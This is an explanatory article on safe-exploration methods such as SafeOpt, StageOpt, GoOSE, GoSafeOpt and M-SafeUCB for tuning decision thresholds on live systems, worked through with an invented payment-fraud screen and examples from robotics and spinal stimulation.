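# Safe-set methods for tuning decision thresholds in live systems

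## Tuning a decision threshold on a live system

A decision threshold is the cut-off on a score at which an automated system changes its action. A bank's model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the bank lends to people whose risk falls below the cut-off. A moderation tool scores posts and removes those above some value. Payment companies also use scores to block card payments. For example, Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows the record of a charge with a risk score of 92, which the company blocked "as too risky". Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that merchants can move the cut-off to block more or fewer payments.

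Safe-set methods tune a threshold, θ, while the system runs. They try one value at a time on live cases, allow only values that the data so far show to be acceptably safe, and widen the permitted range as evidence comes in. A setting is one value of θ, or one combination of values for several parameters. A trial runs one setting on live cases for a fixed period and records the results.

### A payment screen

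This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses a model to give each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. Its screen approves payments that score below θ and blocks the rest. The company receives 50,000 payments each week, and a trial lasts one week. It has run the screen at θ = 0.30 for a long time and knows that the harm there is tolerable, so 0.30 is its seed setting, the safe setting from which tuning starts. The company wants to raise θ so that more honest customers can pay, but a higher θ would also let more fraud through.

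The harm function g(θ) gives the expected harm of each setting, here the number of fraudulent payments approved per 100 received:

g(θ) = 100 × P_θ(score below θ and payment fraudulent)

The subscript on P is there because the mix of payments that arrive may itself depend on θ. The harm limit c is the largest value of g(θ) that a trial may have, and the company sets it at 2.0:

g(θ) ≤ c = 2.0

At the limit, the screen would approve 1,000 fraudulent payments in a week. Blocking every payment would bring g to zero and ruin the business, so the company wants the setting that approves the most honest payments while g stays within the limit.

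Card networks impose limits of roughly this sort. Visa's fact sheet on monitoring (2025) sets the threshold for an "excessive" merchant at 1.5% from 1 April 2026 in several regions, including the United States and the European Union. The payment processor Checkout.com, in *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, gives the earlier figure as 2.2%, with fraud reports and disputes counted together. Research papers often write the same constraint with the sign flipped, as a reward that must never fall below a floor, and call the floor a "safety threshold".

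### What past records leave out

The company has years of records from θ = 0.30, and finding the best setting in them would be much cheaper than experimenting on customers. This mostly works for a stricter setting. Every payment that scored between 0.25 and 0.30 went through, and the company later learned which ones were fraudulent, so it can work out what g(0.25) would have been. The records are incomplete for a looser setting, because the screen blocked every payment that scored between 0.30 and 0.35 and nobody knows which of them were fraudulent.

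*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this situation. A system has selective labels when true outcomes appear only for cases on which the system took a certain action. The paper's main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same problem at a microlending company he once advised. The company had repayment data on loans that its officers made and the model would have refused, but no such data where the officers refused and the model would have lent, because those loans were never made.

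D'Amour also explains that, without further assumptions, the resulting uncertainty grows in proportion to the share of cases that the old rule refused and the new rule would accept. Suppose that g(0.30) is 1.2 and that 3 in every 100 payments score between 0.30 and 0.35. Then g(0.35) could be anything from 1.2, if all of those payments are honest, to 4.2, if all are fraudulent. The limit of 2.0 is within that range, so the records are not enough to determine whether 0.35 is safe.

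In practice, cases with missing outcomes can outnumber those with recorded ones. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, assembled training data from eBay's payment system with about 2.06 million approved payments with fraud labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. Testing a model only on approved cases also misleads. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants misstated both the accuracy and the fairness of the algorithms for applicants as a whole.

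Many statistical methods for filling in missing outcomes need an assumption that a fixed threshold breaks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under strict overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of revealing its outcome. A payment scoring 0.31 had no such chance, because the screen always blocks it. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues addressed this problem for a risk score used to advise judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. They considered every outcome pattern consistent with 1,891 cases and looked for the rule with the best worst-case result. They could safely classify more arrestees as lower risk when they gave new violent crime little weight, but the method kept the existing rule when they gave it heavy weight. For the overall release recommendation,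 the data were too noisy to justify any change. A cautious analysis of old data can therefore easily end up recommending the old rule, especially where mistakes do serious harm.

Complete labels would not be enough either, because people react to the rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider a bank that lends to applicants whose predicted default risk is below a threshold. Customers the model rates as risky may have to pay higher interest, which makes default more likely, and applicants may change their payment patterns to get a better score. The payment company has the same problem, because its records describe the fraud people attempt while the threshold is 0.30. If the threshold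 moves to 0.35, payments that score 0.33 start to succeed, and fraudsters have a reason to send more of them.

Fraud can change quickly. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) examined nine weeks of a production payment stream. Eight of the weeks had between 38 and 103 confirmed frauds each. The other had 235, of which 206 came from one coordinated attack. Conventional models trained on earlier payments missed much of the attack, though nothing in the data links it to a change of threshold.

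The remaining option is to collect the missing outcomes. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends something similar to insurers, who tend to investigate only suspicious claims and so can learn the wrong pattern of fraud. It proposes picking claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked. Investigating an innocent claim takes an insurer some time, but a payment company that approves a suspicious payment to learn from it may lose someone's money. If g(0.35) turned out to be 4.0, the company would approve 2,000 fraudulent payments in a one-week trial, twice the limit, and lowering θ again the following Monday would not undo them. The harm may also fall on someone other than whoever runs the trial. In D'Amour's lending case, a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant and never appears in the data.

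### Three different aims

"Tuning safely" can mean at least three things. The company might require only that the setting it finally adopts respects the limit, g(θ_final) ≤ c. It might require that every trial t respects the limit, g(θ_t) ≤ c. Or it might require that the sum of g(θ_t) over all trials stays below a harm budget B. Three ten-week plans show how much these requirements differ.

| Plan | Final setting within the limit | Every trial within the limit | Fraudulent payments approved |
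|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks at g = 4.0, then seven at 1.8 | Yes | No | 12,300 |
| Ten weeks at g = 1.9 | Yes | Yes | 9,500 |
| One week at g = 4.0, then nine at 1.0 | Yes | No | 6,500 |

All three plans end safely, but only the plan with one bad week and nine mild ones stays within a budget of 8,000 fraudulent payments. That plan reaches twice the harm limit in its first week. The plan that stays at 1.9 for ten weeks never exceeds the harm limit, but it exceeds the budget by 1,500 payments.

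The research literature has the same division. Constrained optimization only has to end at a safe setting, while safe exploration requires every trial to be safe. Safe-set methods are a form of safe exploration. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) notes that several well-known methods look for a safe solution but allow unsafe trials during the search, and that a 2016 method by Wu and colleagues constrains the cumulative reward instead.

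### Bounding the harm of an untried setting

Safe exploration has to judge a setting before anyone has run it, and the only material is what happened at other settings. Suppose that a week at θ = 0.30 brings 600 approved frauds among 50,000 payments, or 1.2 per 100, and that all the labels are in when the week ends (in reality many come later). Such a count moves a little by chance, so the company works with an upper confidence bound u(θ), a number that the true harm stays below with a stated probability:

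P(g(θ) ≤ u(θ)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the failure probability, the allowed chance of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, the bound at 0.30 comes to about 1.28.

That covers 0.30 and no other setting. To carry it further, the company has to assume something about how fast harm can change. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on that speed:

|g(θ) − g(θ′)| ≤ L × |θ − θ′|

If L = 20, moving θ by 0.01 changes g by at most 0.2. The harm at 0.32 is then at most 1.28 + 0.40 = 1.68, so the company can certify that setting, which means showing from data and stated assumptions that its harm stays within the limit with the stated probability. At 0.35 the upper bound is 2.28, so that setting stays off limits for now, though its true harm may well be acceptable. Without the assumed limit on how fast g changes, the worst case for 0.35 was 4.2.

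A Gaussian process is a statistical model that links settings more gradually. It treats the harm at each setting as uncertain and assumes that nearby settings have similar harm, so that a result at 0.30 narrows the prediction at 0.32 a great deal and the prediction at 0.60 hardly at all. A formula called the kernel fixes how quickly this influence fades with distance. After each trial the model gives, for every setting, a prediction μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ), and from these an upper bound:

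u(θ) = μ(θ) + β × σ(θ)

The multiplier β controls how cautious the bound is. Take a model that starts from a prediction of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0, at every setting. Its kernel makes the correlation between two settings 0.88 when they lie 0.05 apart and 0.01 when they lie 0.30 apart. After the one week at θ = 0.30, and with β = 2, it gives these values:

| Setting θ | Predicted harm | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Chance that g(θ) ≤ 2.0 |
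|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.30 | over 99.9% |
| 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 1.65 | over 99.9% |
| 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.47 | 2.36 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 2.98 | 1.00 | 4.98 | 16% |

Published guarantees generally need a larger multiplier than 2, since their bounds must hold at every setting in every trial at once.

### Ordinary Bayesian optimization and safe exploration

Engineers who tune systems with slow or costly trials often use Bayesian optimization. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that tests a few random settings, fits a Gaussian process to the results, and picks each new setting by balancing good predictions against high uncertainty. Uncertainty counts in a setting's favour because the setting might turn out to be excellent. One standard rule, GP-UCB, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to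 the predicted reward and tries the setting with the highest sum. If the payment company used the number of honest payments approved as the reward, the rule would not account for g.

Constrained versions consider the limit, but only as one factor among others. A common one multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting meets the constraint. On the figures in the table, that reduces the expected improvement by 11% at 0.35 and by 84% at 0.60. If the expected improvement at 0.60 were seven times that at 0.32, the procedure would still choose 0.60 and run a week-long trial with an 84% chance of breaking the limit. The random settings tried at the start are not discounted at all. When Letham and colleagues tuned a ranking system at Facebook, they began with a live batch of 31 settings drawn from a quasirandom sequence. This approach is reasonable when a bad week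 does little harm.

Safe exploration can use the same Gaussian process but reverses the role of uncertainty, permitting a trial only where the upper bound on harm is at or below c. With the same figures, it would allow 0.32 and refuse 0.35, even though there is an 89% chance that 0.35 is fine.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) compared GP-UCB with SafeOpt, the safe-exploration method that the paper introduced. In a film recommendation task, the floor was the average of all ratings. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion fell below it for one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, whereas SafeOpt very rarely went below the floor in this task. On measurements from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a poor stimulation pattern is often painful, GP-UCB also broke the limit rather quickly, while SafeOpt explored much of the safe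 range. Both comparisons used stored data, so no viewer or animal was exposed to a bad choice. On artificial test functions, GP-UCB found higher rewards than the safe methods could, because it could search anywhere.

Safe exploration also depends on prior assumptions. Sui and colleagues assume that at least one setting is known to be safe at the outset, and that the reward function is smooth enough for the result at one setting to be evidence about its neighbours. Without a known safe setting, the first trial might be unsafe. If the reward function were not smooth enough, the company could run the system at 0.30 for a thousand weeks and still have no grounds for trying 0.31.

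## How the set of permitted settings grows

A safe starting point and a limit on how fast harm can change give the payment company grounds for trying 0.31. The result may justify trying 0.32, and so on outwards. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, turns this idea into a procedure that repeats after every trial. Several later methods build on it.

The paper uses one function, such as a film's rating, as both the quantity to maximize and the measure of safety. The formulas below keep harm under the limit c, so their inequalities point the other way. They also use a separate function r(θ) for the reward, which here is the number of honest payments approved. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to separate reward and safety functions for robots, where a controller can follow its path closely on average and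 still overshoot.

### One round of SafeOpt

Before the first round, the company makes a finite list of candidates, here every value of θ from 0.30 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. It also specifies the seed set S_0 = {0.30}, the harm limit c = 2.0, the Lipschitz constant L and a Gaussian process for each of the two functions.

Round t begins with confidence intervals. For every candidate, the Gaussian process gives a range in which the true harm should lie:

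Q_t(θ) = [μ_{t−1}(θ) − β_t × σ_{t−1}(θ), μ_{t−1}(θ) + β_t × σ_{t−1}(θ)]

The multiplier β_t may now change from round to round. SafeOpt keeps only the part of the range that agrees with all earlier rounds:

C_t(θ) = C_{t−1}(θ) ∩ Q_t(θ)

C_t(θ) has lower end ℓ_t(θ) and upper end u_t(θ). Because of the intersection, an interval can shrink but never widen, so a certified setting stays certified. This helps with the proofs, but it is odd for a system facing fraudsters who may change their habits.

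The safe set follows from the upper bounds:

S_t = all θ′ such that u_t(θ) + L × |θ − θ′| ≤ c for some θ in S_{t−1}

A candidate setting is added to the permitted set if, for at least one setting already in the set, the upper bound plus the largest rise that L allows between the two settings does not exceed the safety limit.

Take L = 5, in frauds per 100 payments per unit of θ, so that moving θ by 0.1 changes the harm by at most 0.5. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the harm at θ = 0.30 runs from 1.0 to 1.2. The upper bound is 0.8 below the limit, and 0.8 / 5 = 0.16, so the company can certify every setting up to 0.46. If the interval ran from 0.5 to 1.7 instead, the upper bound would be only 0.3 below the limit and the range would end at 0.36. The best estimate is 1.1 in both cases, but a week of 50,000 payments gives roughly the narrow interval, while the first four hours give the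 wide one. A larger L can shrink the range just as much. With L = 20, as in the earlier example, and an upper bound of 1.2, the company could certify settings only up to 0.34.

The company now has 17 permitted settings and has to decide which to run. Some of them are possible expanders, meaning that a good enough result there would certify something new:

G_t = all θ in S_t such that ℓ_t(θ) + L × |θ − θ′| ≤ c for some θ′ outside S_t

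This formula uses the lower bound on harm to find which settings a trial could certify if it went as well as the data still allow. At 0.30 the lower bound is 1.0, which would certify 0.50, so 0.30 is an expander. At 0.46 the Gaussian process has little data and might give an interval from 0.9 to 2.6. A harm of 0.9 there would certify settings up to 0.68, so 0.46 is an expander too. The upper bound at 0.46 is above the limit, but the company may still run that setting because the result at 0.30 and the assumed L certify it.

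Other permitted settings are possible maximizers, which could still turn out to have the highest reward. With ℓʳ and uʳ as the bounds on the reward:

M_t = all θ in S_t such that uʳ_t(θ) ≥ the largest ℓʳ_t(θ′) in S_t

If the data show that a threshold of 0.46 lets through at least 47,000 honest payments a week and a threshold of 0.30 lets through at most 46,200, then 0.30 cannot be the threshold that lets through the most.

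SafeOpt runs the most uncertain setting in either group, which is the one with the widest interval:

θ_t = the θ in G_t ∪ M_t with the largest w_t(θ) = u_t(θ) − ℓ_t(θ)

With two functions, w_t(θ) is the wider of the two intervals after rescaling, which is needed because reward is measured in payments and harm in frauds per 100. On harm alone, the interval is 1.7 wide at 0.46 and 0.2 wide at 0.30, so the company runs 0.46 for a week. It adds the results to both Gaussian processes and starts the next round. If it has to choose the best setting at any point, it takes the permitted setting with the highest lower bound on reward.

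### Why the steps get shorter

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that, early on, the most uncertain candidates usually lie at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the company always runs the loosest permitted setting, and each week the upper bound is 0.10 above the true harm.

| Trial at θ | True harm | Upper bound | Slack | Loosest permitted setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
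| 0.46 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.52 | 1.75 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.56 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The first step moves the threshold by 0.16 and the fourth moves it by 0.01. At 0.56 the slack is too small to reach the next candidate, even though the true harm at 0.57 is only 1.91. The company can go further only by running 0.56 again to narrow the bound. A second week would cut the margin to about 0.07, which is enough to certify 0.57. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so cutting it from 0.10 to 0.02 would take 25 weeks of data at the same setting.

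Sui and colleagues describe the end point of this process with a one-step operator. Suppose the company could learn the harm of every setting in a set S to within an error ε. The settings it could then certify are:

R_ε(S) = S, together with all θ′ such that g(θ) + ε + L × |θ − θ′| ≤ c for some θ in S

The reachable set R̄_ε(S_0) is the result of applying the operator repeatedly until it adds no new settings. It contains every setting that a chain of safe steps from the seed set can certify. In the payment example, the harm rises by 0.03 for each step of 0.01 beyond 0.56 and reaches 2.00 at 0.60. With ε = 0.10, the reachable set ends at 0.56. With perfect knowledge of each tested setting (ε = 0), it ends at 0.59, because the slack there is 0.03, less than the 0.05 needed for one more step when L = 5. The setting 0.60 is safe, but no method that relies on these assumptions could establish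 that.

The fair benchmark for a safe method is therefore the best setting in the reachable set, not the best overall. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt comes within ε of that benchmark after a finite number of trials. While the safe set stays the same, each trial narrows the widest interval among the candidates. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the set or the company has already certified everything in R̄_ε(S_0). The bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε², so a company that wants to halve the error should expect to need at least four times as many trials.

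### Missing the best setting beyond a gap

The reachable set may also leave out large regions that are safe. For example, a parameter's harm might be 1.2 at 0.3, rise to an unsafe 2.4 at 0.6, and fall to 1.5 at 0.8, where the reward is highest. A safe method that starts at 0.3 will never try 0.8. To certify 0.8 in one jump, it would need a tested setting with enough slack to cover the whole distance, but that much slack would also certify 0.6, which cannot happen if L is correct. The slack reaches zero at the near edge of the unsafe region, so expansion towards 0.8 stops there.

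More data or better-chosen trials would not help, because the obstacle is in the harm function. The company could reach the settings on the far side only by starting with a second seed there, and SafeOpt would then expand from both seeds.

With a single fraud threshold and a fixed stream of payments, the range of safe settings has no gaps, since approving more payments can only add fraud. Systems with several parameters can have gaps. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) report one that they found while tuning a simulated robot arm. They first mapped the safe region with a grid search, which would have been too risky on a real arm, and found that it was split into separate parts. SafeOpt started in a part where the initial controller was already close to the best available there, and after 200 trials it had hardly improved on that controller.

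### How SafeOpt did in its own tests

Sui and colleagues tested the method in three ways. For the simulations, they drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and ran each from 100 safe seeds, with 100 trials per run. They compared the method with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and Safe-UCB, a simpler safe rule that always runs the permitted setting with the highest upper bound on reward.

SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were both very unlikely to pick an unsafe setting, but SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable reward on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it did not run settings at the edge of its safe set if their rewards were poor, so it never learned whether the settings beyond them were safe. SafeOpt runs such settings because they are expanders, even when they cannot be the best. These simulations were an easy test, however, because the functions came from the same kind of Gaussian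 process that the algorithm assumed, and L was estimated from other functions drawn in the same way.

The film test replayed stored ratings from MovieLens, a dataset in which 943 people rated some of 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues used one group of users to learn 20 features of each film, then let the algorithms pick films for new users, up to 300 picks each. The algorithms could pick only films the user had already rated, so every pick had a recorded rating. SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable set than Safe-UCB. The test is weak evidence of which method finds the best film sooner, because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and every algorithm found a top-rated film quickly.

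The third test replayed records of 351 stimulations in injured rats, with 126 electrode configurations. The response measured was activity in the leg muscles. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB had better average responses than GP-UCB. But the researchers had fitted the kernel to data from those same 351 stimulations. A clinic starting with a new patient would have no such data and would have to guess how quickly the response changes from one configuration to the next.

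I think these results are good evidence that the algorithm does what the theory predicts when its model is about right. They are weaker evidence about live use, where the model may be wrong and there is no recorded answer to check against.

### Several limits at once

Most live systems have more than one way to do harm. The payment company might also want to keep customer complaints below 0.5 per 100 payments. In the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, each kind of harm has its own function g_i and its own limit, and a setting is permitted only if it passes all of them:

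S_t = all θ′ that pass the safe-set condition for every g_i

If the fraud results certify settings up to 0.46 but the complaint results certify them only up to 0.41, the company may use settings up to 0.41. Each trial measures every function, so adding another limit requires no separate trials, but the strictest limit always determines the loosest permitted setting.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. In one experiment, the algorithm used 30 flights to tune two control gains for a one-metre change of position. The candidates deliberately included gains that would certainly have crashed the drone. The algorithm found a much smoother and faster controller than the initial one, and no flight broke the safety limit. In a second task, with a different controller, they also ran the search without the safety constraint, and it eventually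 tried an unsafe setting.

The same paper deals with circumstances the operator cannot choose, which it calls contexts. These might be the battery level or the weather for a drone, or the holiday season for a payment company. The Gaussian process can treat harm in November and December as similar but not identical, so results from one month narrow the intervals for the other. The guarantee then holds only if every context that comes up has at least one permitted setting. If the company has none for December, it has to stop and ask someone who knows the business.

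### Choosing trials more economically

SafeOpt mixes two tasks, enlarging the safe set and finding the best setting inside it, and compares them by the width of their intervals. This is awkward when one interval is measured in payments and the other in frauds per 100. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) separated the tasks in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their method, StageOpt, first runs only expanders, each time choosing the one whose harm is most uncertain. When the safe set stops growing, or after a fixed number of trials, it switches to an ordinary optimizer such as GP-UCB, restricted to the permitted settings, so it never has to compare reward with harm. In simulations with one or three safety functions, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

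The StageOpt paper also reports a live experiment in which a patient with paralysis in all four limbs took part in 564 trials of spinal stimulation over ten weeks to improve grip. The algorithm chose no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials its patterns were clearly outperforming the physicians' best choice. This experiment is much closer to real use than a replay of old ratings, but it had only one patient and no comparison group. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same. If the patient was recovering during those ten weeks, some of the later improvement may have come from the recovery.

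StageOpt can waste trials because it maps the whole safe set even when the best setting is far from its edge. GoOSE (Turchetta et al., 2019) expands the set only where this might be useful. An optimizer without safety constraints suggests a setting. If that setting is already certified as safe, GoOSE runs it. Otherwise, GoOSE runs permitted settings that could help certify the suggestion, until it can either certify it or rule it out.

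GoOSE keeps two versions of the safe set. The pessimistic version uses the upper bounds on harm and contains the settings that the company may run now. The optimistic version uses the lower bounds and contains every setting that might still be certified. Suppose the optimizer suggests 0.60 when the company has certified settings up to 0.46. The lower bound on harm at 0.46 is 0.9, which means that 0.60 might still be certified, so GoOSE runs a trial at or near 0.46. If the harm there turned out to be 1.95, GoOSE would drop 0.60 from the optimistic set and the optimizer would suggest another setting.

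Turchetta and colleagues compared the three methods on random functions with one and two parameters. GoOSE converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was bigger with two parameters, where the safe set has a longer edge and more of that edge is irrelevant. They also simulated a rover finding routes that avoided steep slopes on maps of 16 Mars sites. To find a first safe path, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as an earlier method that explored without a goal. Tuning a single fraud threshold would probably benefit much less from GoOSE. Honest approvals and fraud both rise with θ, so the best permitted setting is at the edge of the safe set, where any sensible method would already be searching.

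All of these methods, in their original form, need a value for L, and in practice hardly anyone knows it. If L is too low, the company may run unsafe settings. If it is too high, the safe set barely grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore recommend leaving L out and certifying a setting directly from its own upper bound:

S_t = S_0, together with all θ such that u_t(θ) ≤ c

The safety result still holds after this change if the assumptions about the Gaussian process are correct. The proof that the method eventually explores the whole reachable set is harder to extend, because it is difficult to predict how far a Gaussian process will generalize from noisy results.

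Even with this safe set, a method may still use L to decide which settings count as expanders. Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, removed it there as well. Their method asks how much a trial at θ would reveal about whether some other setting z is safe. They measure the uncertainty about z by its entropy, where p is the probability that z is safe:

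H(z) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when p is one half and zero when the answer is certain. In the earlier table, 0.35 had an 89% chance of being safe and 0.60 had a 16% chance, which gives entropies of 0.50 and 0.63 bits. The method looks for the permitted trial that would most reduce one of these entropies, on average over its possible results. A trial at 0.32 would give a lot of information about 0.35, because the two are close, and almost none about 0.60. So the company would run a trial at or near 0.32 to learn about 0.35, even though 0.60 is more uncertain.

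This differs from picking the widest interval when some settings give noisier results than others. An interval may be wide because trials at that setting are noisy, and another week of them would not narrow it much. The method of Bottero and colleagues accounts for this noise. It also needs no grid of candidates, which matters more as the number of parameters grows. The payment company has 71 candidates for one parameter, but a grid with the same spacing for five parameters would have about 1.8 billion.

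On 100 random functions, the method enlarged the safe set as well as or better than every version of StageOpt tested, and about as well as a rule by Berkenkamp and colleagues that also doesn't use L. StageOpt's performance depended on L. If L was set too high, StageOpt could run out of expanders near the limit, and if it was set too low, nearly every setting looked like an expander, so StageOpt ran trials where there was little to learn. All the tests were simulations, with intervals wide enough to protect each trial separately but not the whole series. The method's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that if the safe set stops growing, the method will eventually explore all of it, but not that the set will grow to include everything reachable.

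### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

None of these changes lets a method reach safe settings that are separated from the known safe ones by unsafe settings. GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija and colleagues developed for robots, can reach them by trying settings it has not certified as safe and interrupting the run before it becomes unsafe.

The algorithm starts like SafeOpt, by exploring the region around the seed set. While a safe controller moves the arm, the algorithm records every position and velocity the arm passes through. Each of these states has a backup, which is the controller that was running when the state was recorded. If controller a once took the arm safely onwards from state x, it will do so again however the arm got to x, because the future motion depends only on the current state and the controller.

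When the local region has nothing more to offer, GoSafeOpt picks an uncertified controller a long way off and starts it. At each measurement it looks for a recorded state x_s, with its controller a_s, that is close enough to the current state x:

margin of a_s ≥ L_x × (distance from x to x_s + Ξ)

The margin is the lower bound on how far a_s keeps the arm from its limit. L_x bounds how fast safety can change between states, and Ξ is the furthest the arm can move before the next measurement. If no recorded state meets the condition, the algorithm switches to the backup with the most room to spare and marks the attempt as failed. If the run finishes without a switch, the new controller was safe, and GoSafeOpt adds it to the safe set, where it serves as a seed on the far side of the gap.

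In the simulation where SafeOpt got stuck, GoSafeOpt found the separate region and came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt, and the few failures happened during local exploration, not during the jumps. On a harder simulated task, a constrained optimizer that allows unsafe trials found equally good controllers but averaged more than fifteen unsafe trials, while GoSafeOpt had none. Sukhija and colleagues then tested GoSafeOpt on a real robot arm that had to follow a path beside a wall. The arm never hit the wall in three runs of 50 trials, and the backup turned it away when it came too close. After tuning, the arm followed the path better than it did with the manufacturer's settings.

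### Whether a threshold system can have a backup

Such a backup would be useful to a payment company even without a gap to cross, because the company could try 0.80 straight away instead of working towards it over many weeks. The company does have something that looks like a backup, since it can reset θ to 0.30 in seconds.

Suppose the harm at 0.80 is 2.8, so a full week there would let through 1,400 fraudulent payments. If the company noticed the problem after one day and went back to 0.30, where the harm is 1.1, the week's total would be about 670, within the weekly limit of 1,000. But the day at 0.80 would still break the limit for a trial, and the 200 frauds approved that day would already have cost someone money.

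The robot's backup, by contrast, acts before the harm occurs. As an arm approaches a wall, its distance from the wall can be measured while there is still time to turn. Payments have no such gradual approach to harm. The money moves when the company approves a payment, and the company often learns only much later that the payment was fraudulent.

GoSafeOpt's proof also requires that safety depend on the worst single moment of a run, such as a robot's smallest distance to a wall. Sukhija and colleagues explicitly exclude harm that accumulates, because a run could be acceptable both before and after the switch to a backup setting and still do too much harm in total. Fraud losses accumulate in this way, so the guarantee would not apply to them.

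A closer equivalent would be a delay between the decision and its effect. If the company approves a payment that scores 0.70 but waits two days before shipping the goods, it can still cancel if a warning arrives in time. The delay makes honest customers wait longer, and it helps only with fraud discovered within the two days. Decisions in other systems are harder to reverse. A moderator can take down a harmful post but cannot undo its effect on people who have already read it, and a lender that has paid out a bad loan may never get the money back.

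## Thresholds where loosening can only add harm

SafeOpt has to allow for harm that rises and falls in any way L permits. With a payment screen, the company knows more than that. When it raises θ from 0.30 to 0.35, the screen still approves every payment it approved before, and it adds those that score between 0.30 and 0.35. Some of the added payments may be fraudulent, but none of them can undo an earlier fraud. For a fixed stream of payments, this means:

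g(θ′) ≤ g(θ) whenever θ′ ≤ θ

Harm is a monotone function of a threshold if loosening the threshold can never reduce it. For example, the number of bad loans can only rise or stay the same when a bank relaxes its cut-off, as can the number of harmful posts that stay up when a moderation tool removes fewer posts.

If the company certifies 0.46, it has also certified every stricter setting, including those it has never run. If 0.60 breaks the limit, so does every looser setting. The safe settings therefore form a single range, and the company only has to find its upper end. But monotonicity can't establish that the next looser setting is safe, which still depends on an assumption about smoothness.

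With two thresholds, the ordering is only partial. Suppose the company certifies 0.46 for domestic payments together with 0.30 for foreign ones. That covers every pair that is no looser on either threshold, but it gives no evidence about 0.40 for domestic payments with 0.35 for foreign ones, because that pair is looser on one threshold and stricter on the other. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* addresses the same problem for combinations of drugs.

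### How M-SafeUCB uses monotonicity

*Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) introduced M-SafeUCB, a method for problems with one "safety variable". Harm never falls as this variable rises, while the other variables, x, can affect harm in more complicated ways. In a drug trial, the safety variable might be the dose and x the patient's age. For the payment company, the safety variable is θ and x could be the type of merchant, since a score of 0.40 may mean something different for groceries than for gift cards.

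Suppose the company tries a new θ for one type of merchant each week. M-SafeUCB first computes the usual upper bound on harm, u_t(θ, x), for every combination. For each x, it then finds the loosest setting at which this bound meets the harm limit:

θ_t(x) = the largest θ such that u_t(θ, x) = c

If the bound is above c at every setting, the method falls back on the strictest one. If the bound is below c everywhere, the whole range is already certified and the method skips that x. From the remaining candidates, it runs the one with the largest standard deviation. Here is an invented example with β = 2 and c = 2.0:

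| Merchant type | Candidate θ | Predicted harm | Standard deviation | Range for the true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 0.62 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.60 to 2.00 |
| Electronics | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 to 2.00 |
| Gift cards | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 2.00 |

All three ranges end at 2.0, so the candidate with the widest range is also the one whose harm could be furthest below the limit. The company sets the gift card threshold to 0.33. If little fraud gets through, the upper bound falls and the next candidate for gift cards will be looser.

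M-SafeUCB doesn't need SafeOpt's search for expanders, because the safe set for each type of merchant has only one edge, and the next settings to certify lie just beyond it. A trial at the edge also helps find the best setting, since honest approvals rise with θ too. In Losalka and Scarlett's experiments, SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computation as M-SafeUCB.

Monotonicity also removes the gaps that can trap SafeOpt, provided that the strictest setting is safe for every x and harm changes continuously. If gift cards have a harm of 1.9 at θ = 0.50, no setting between 0 and 0.50 has a harm above 1.9, so the method can reach 0.50 without passing through an unsafe setting. It can also get past an unsafe region between two values of x by starting from the strictest setting at the new x and working upwards.

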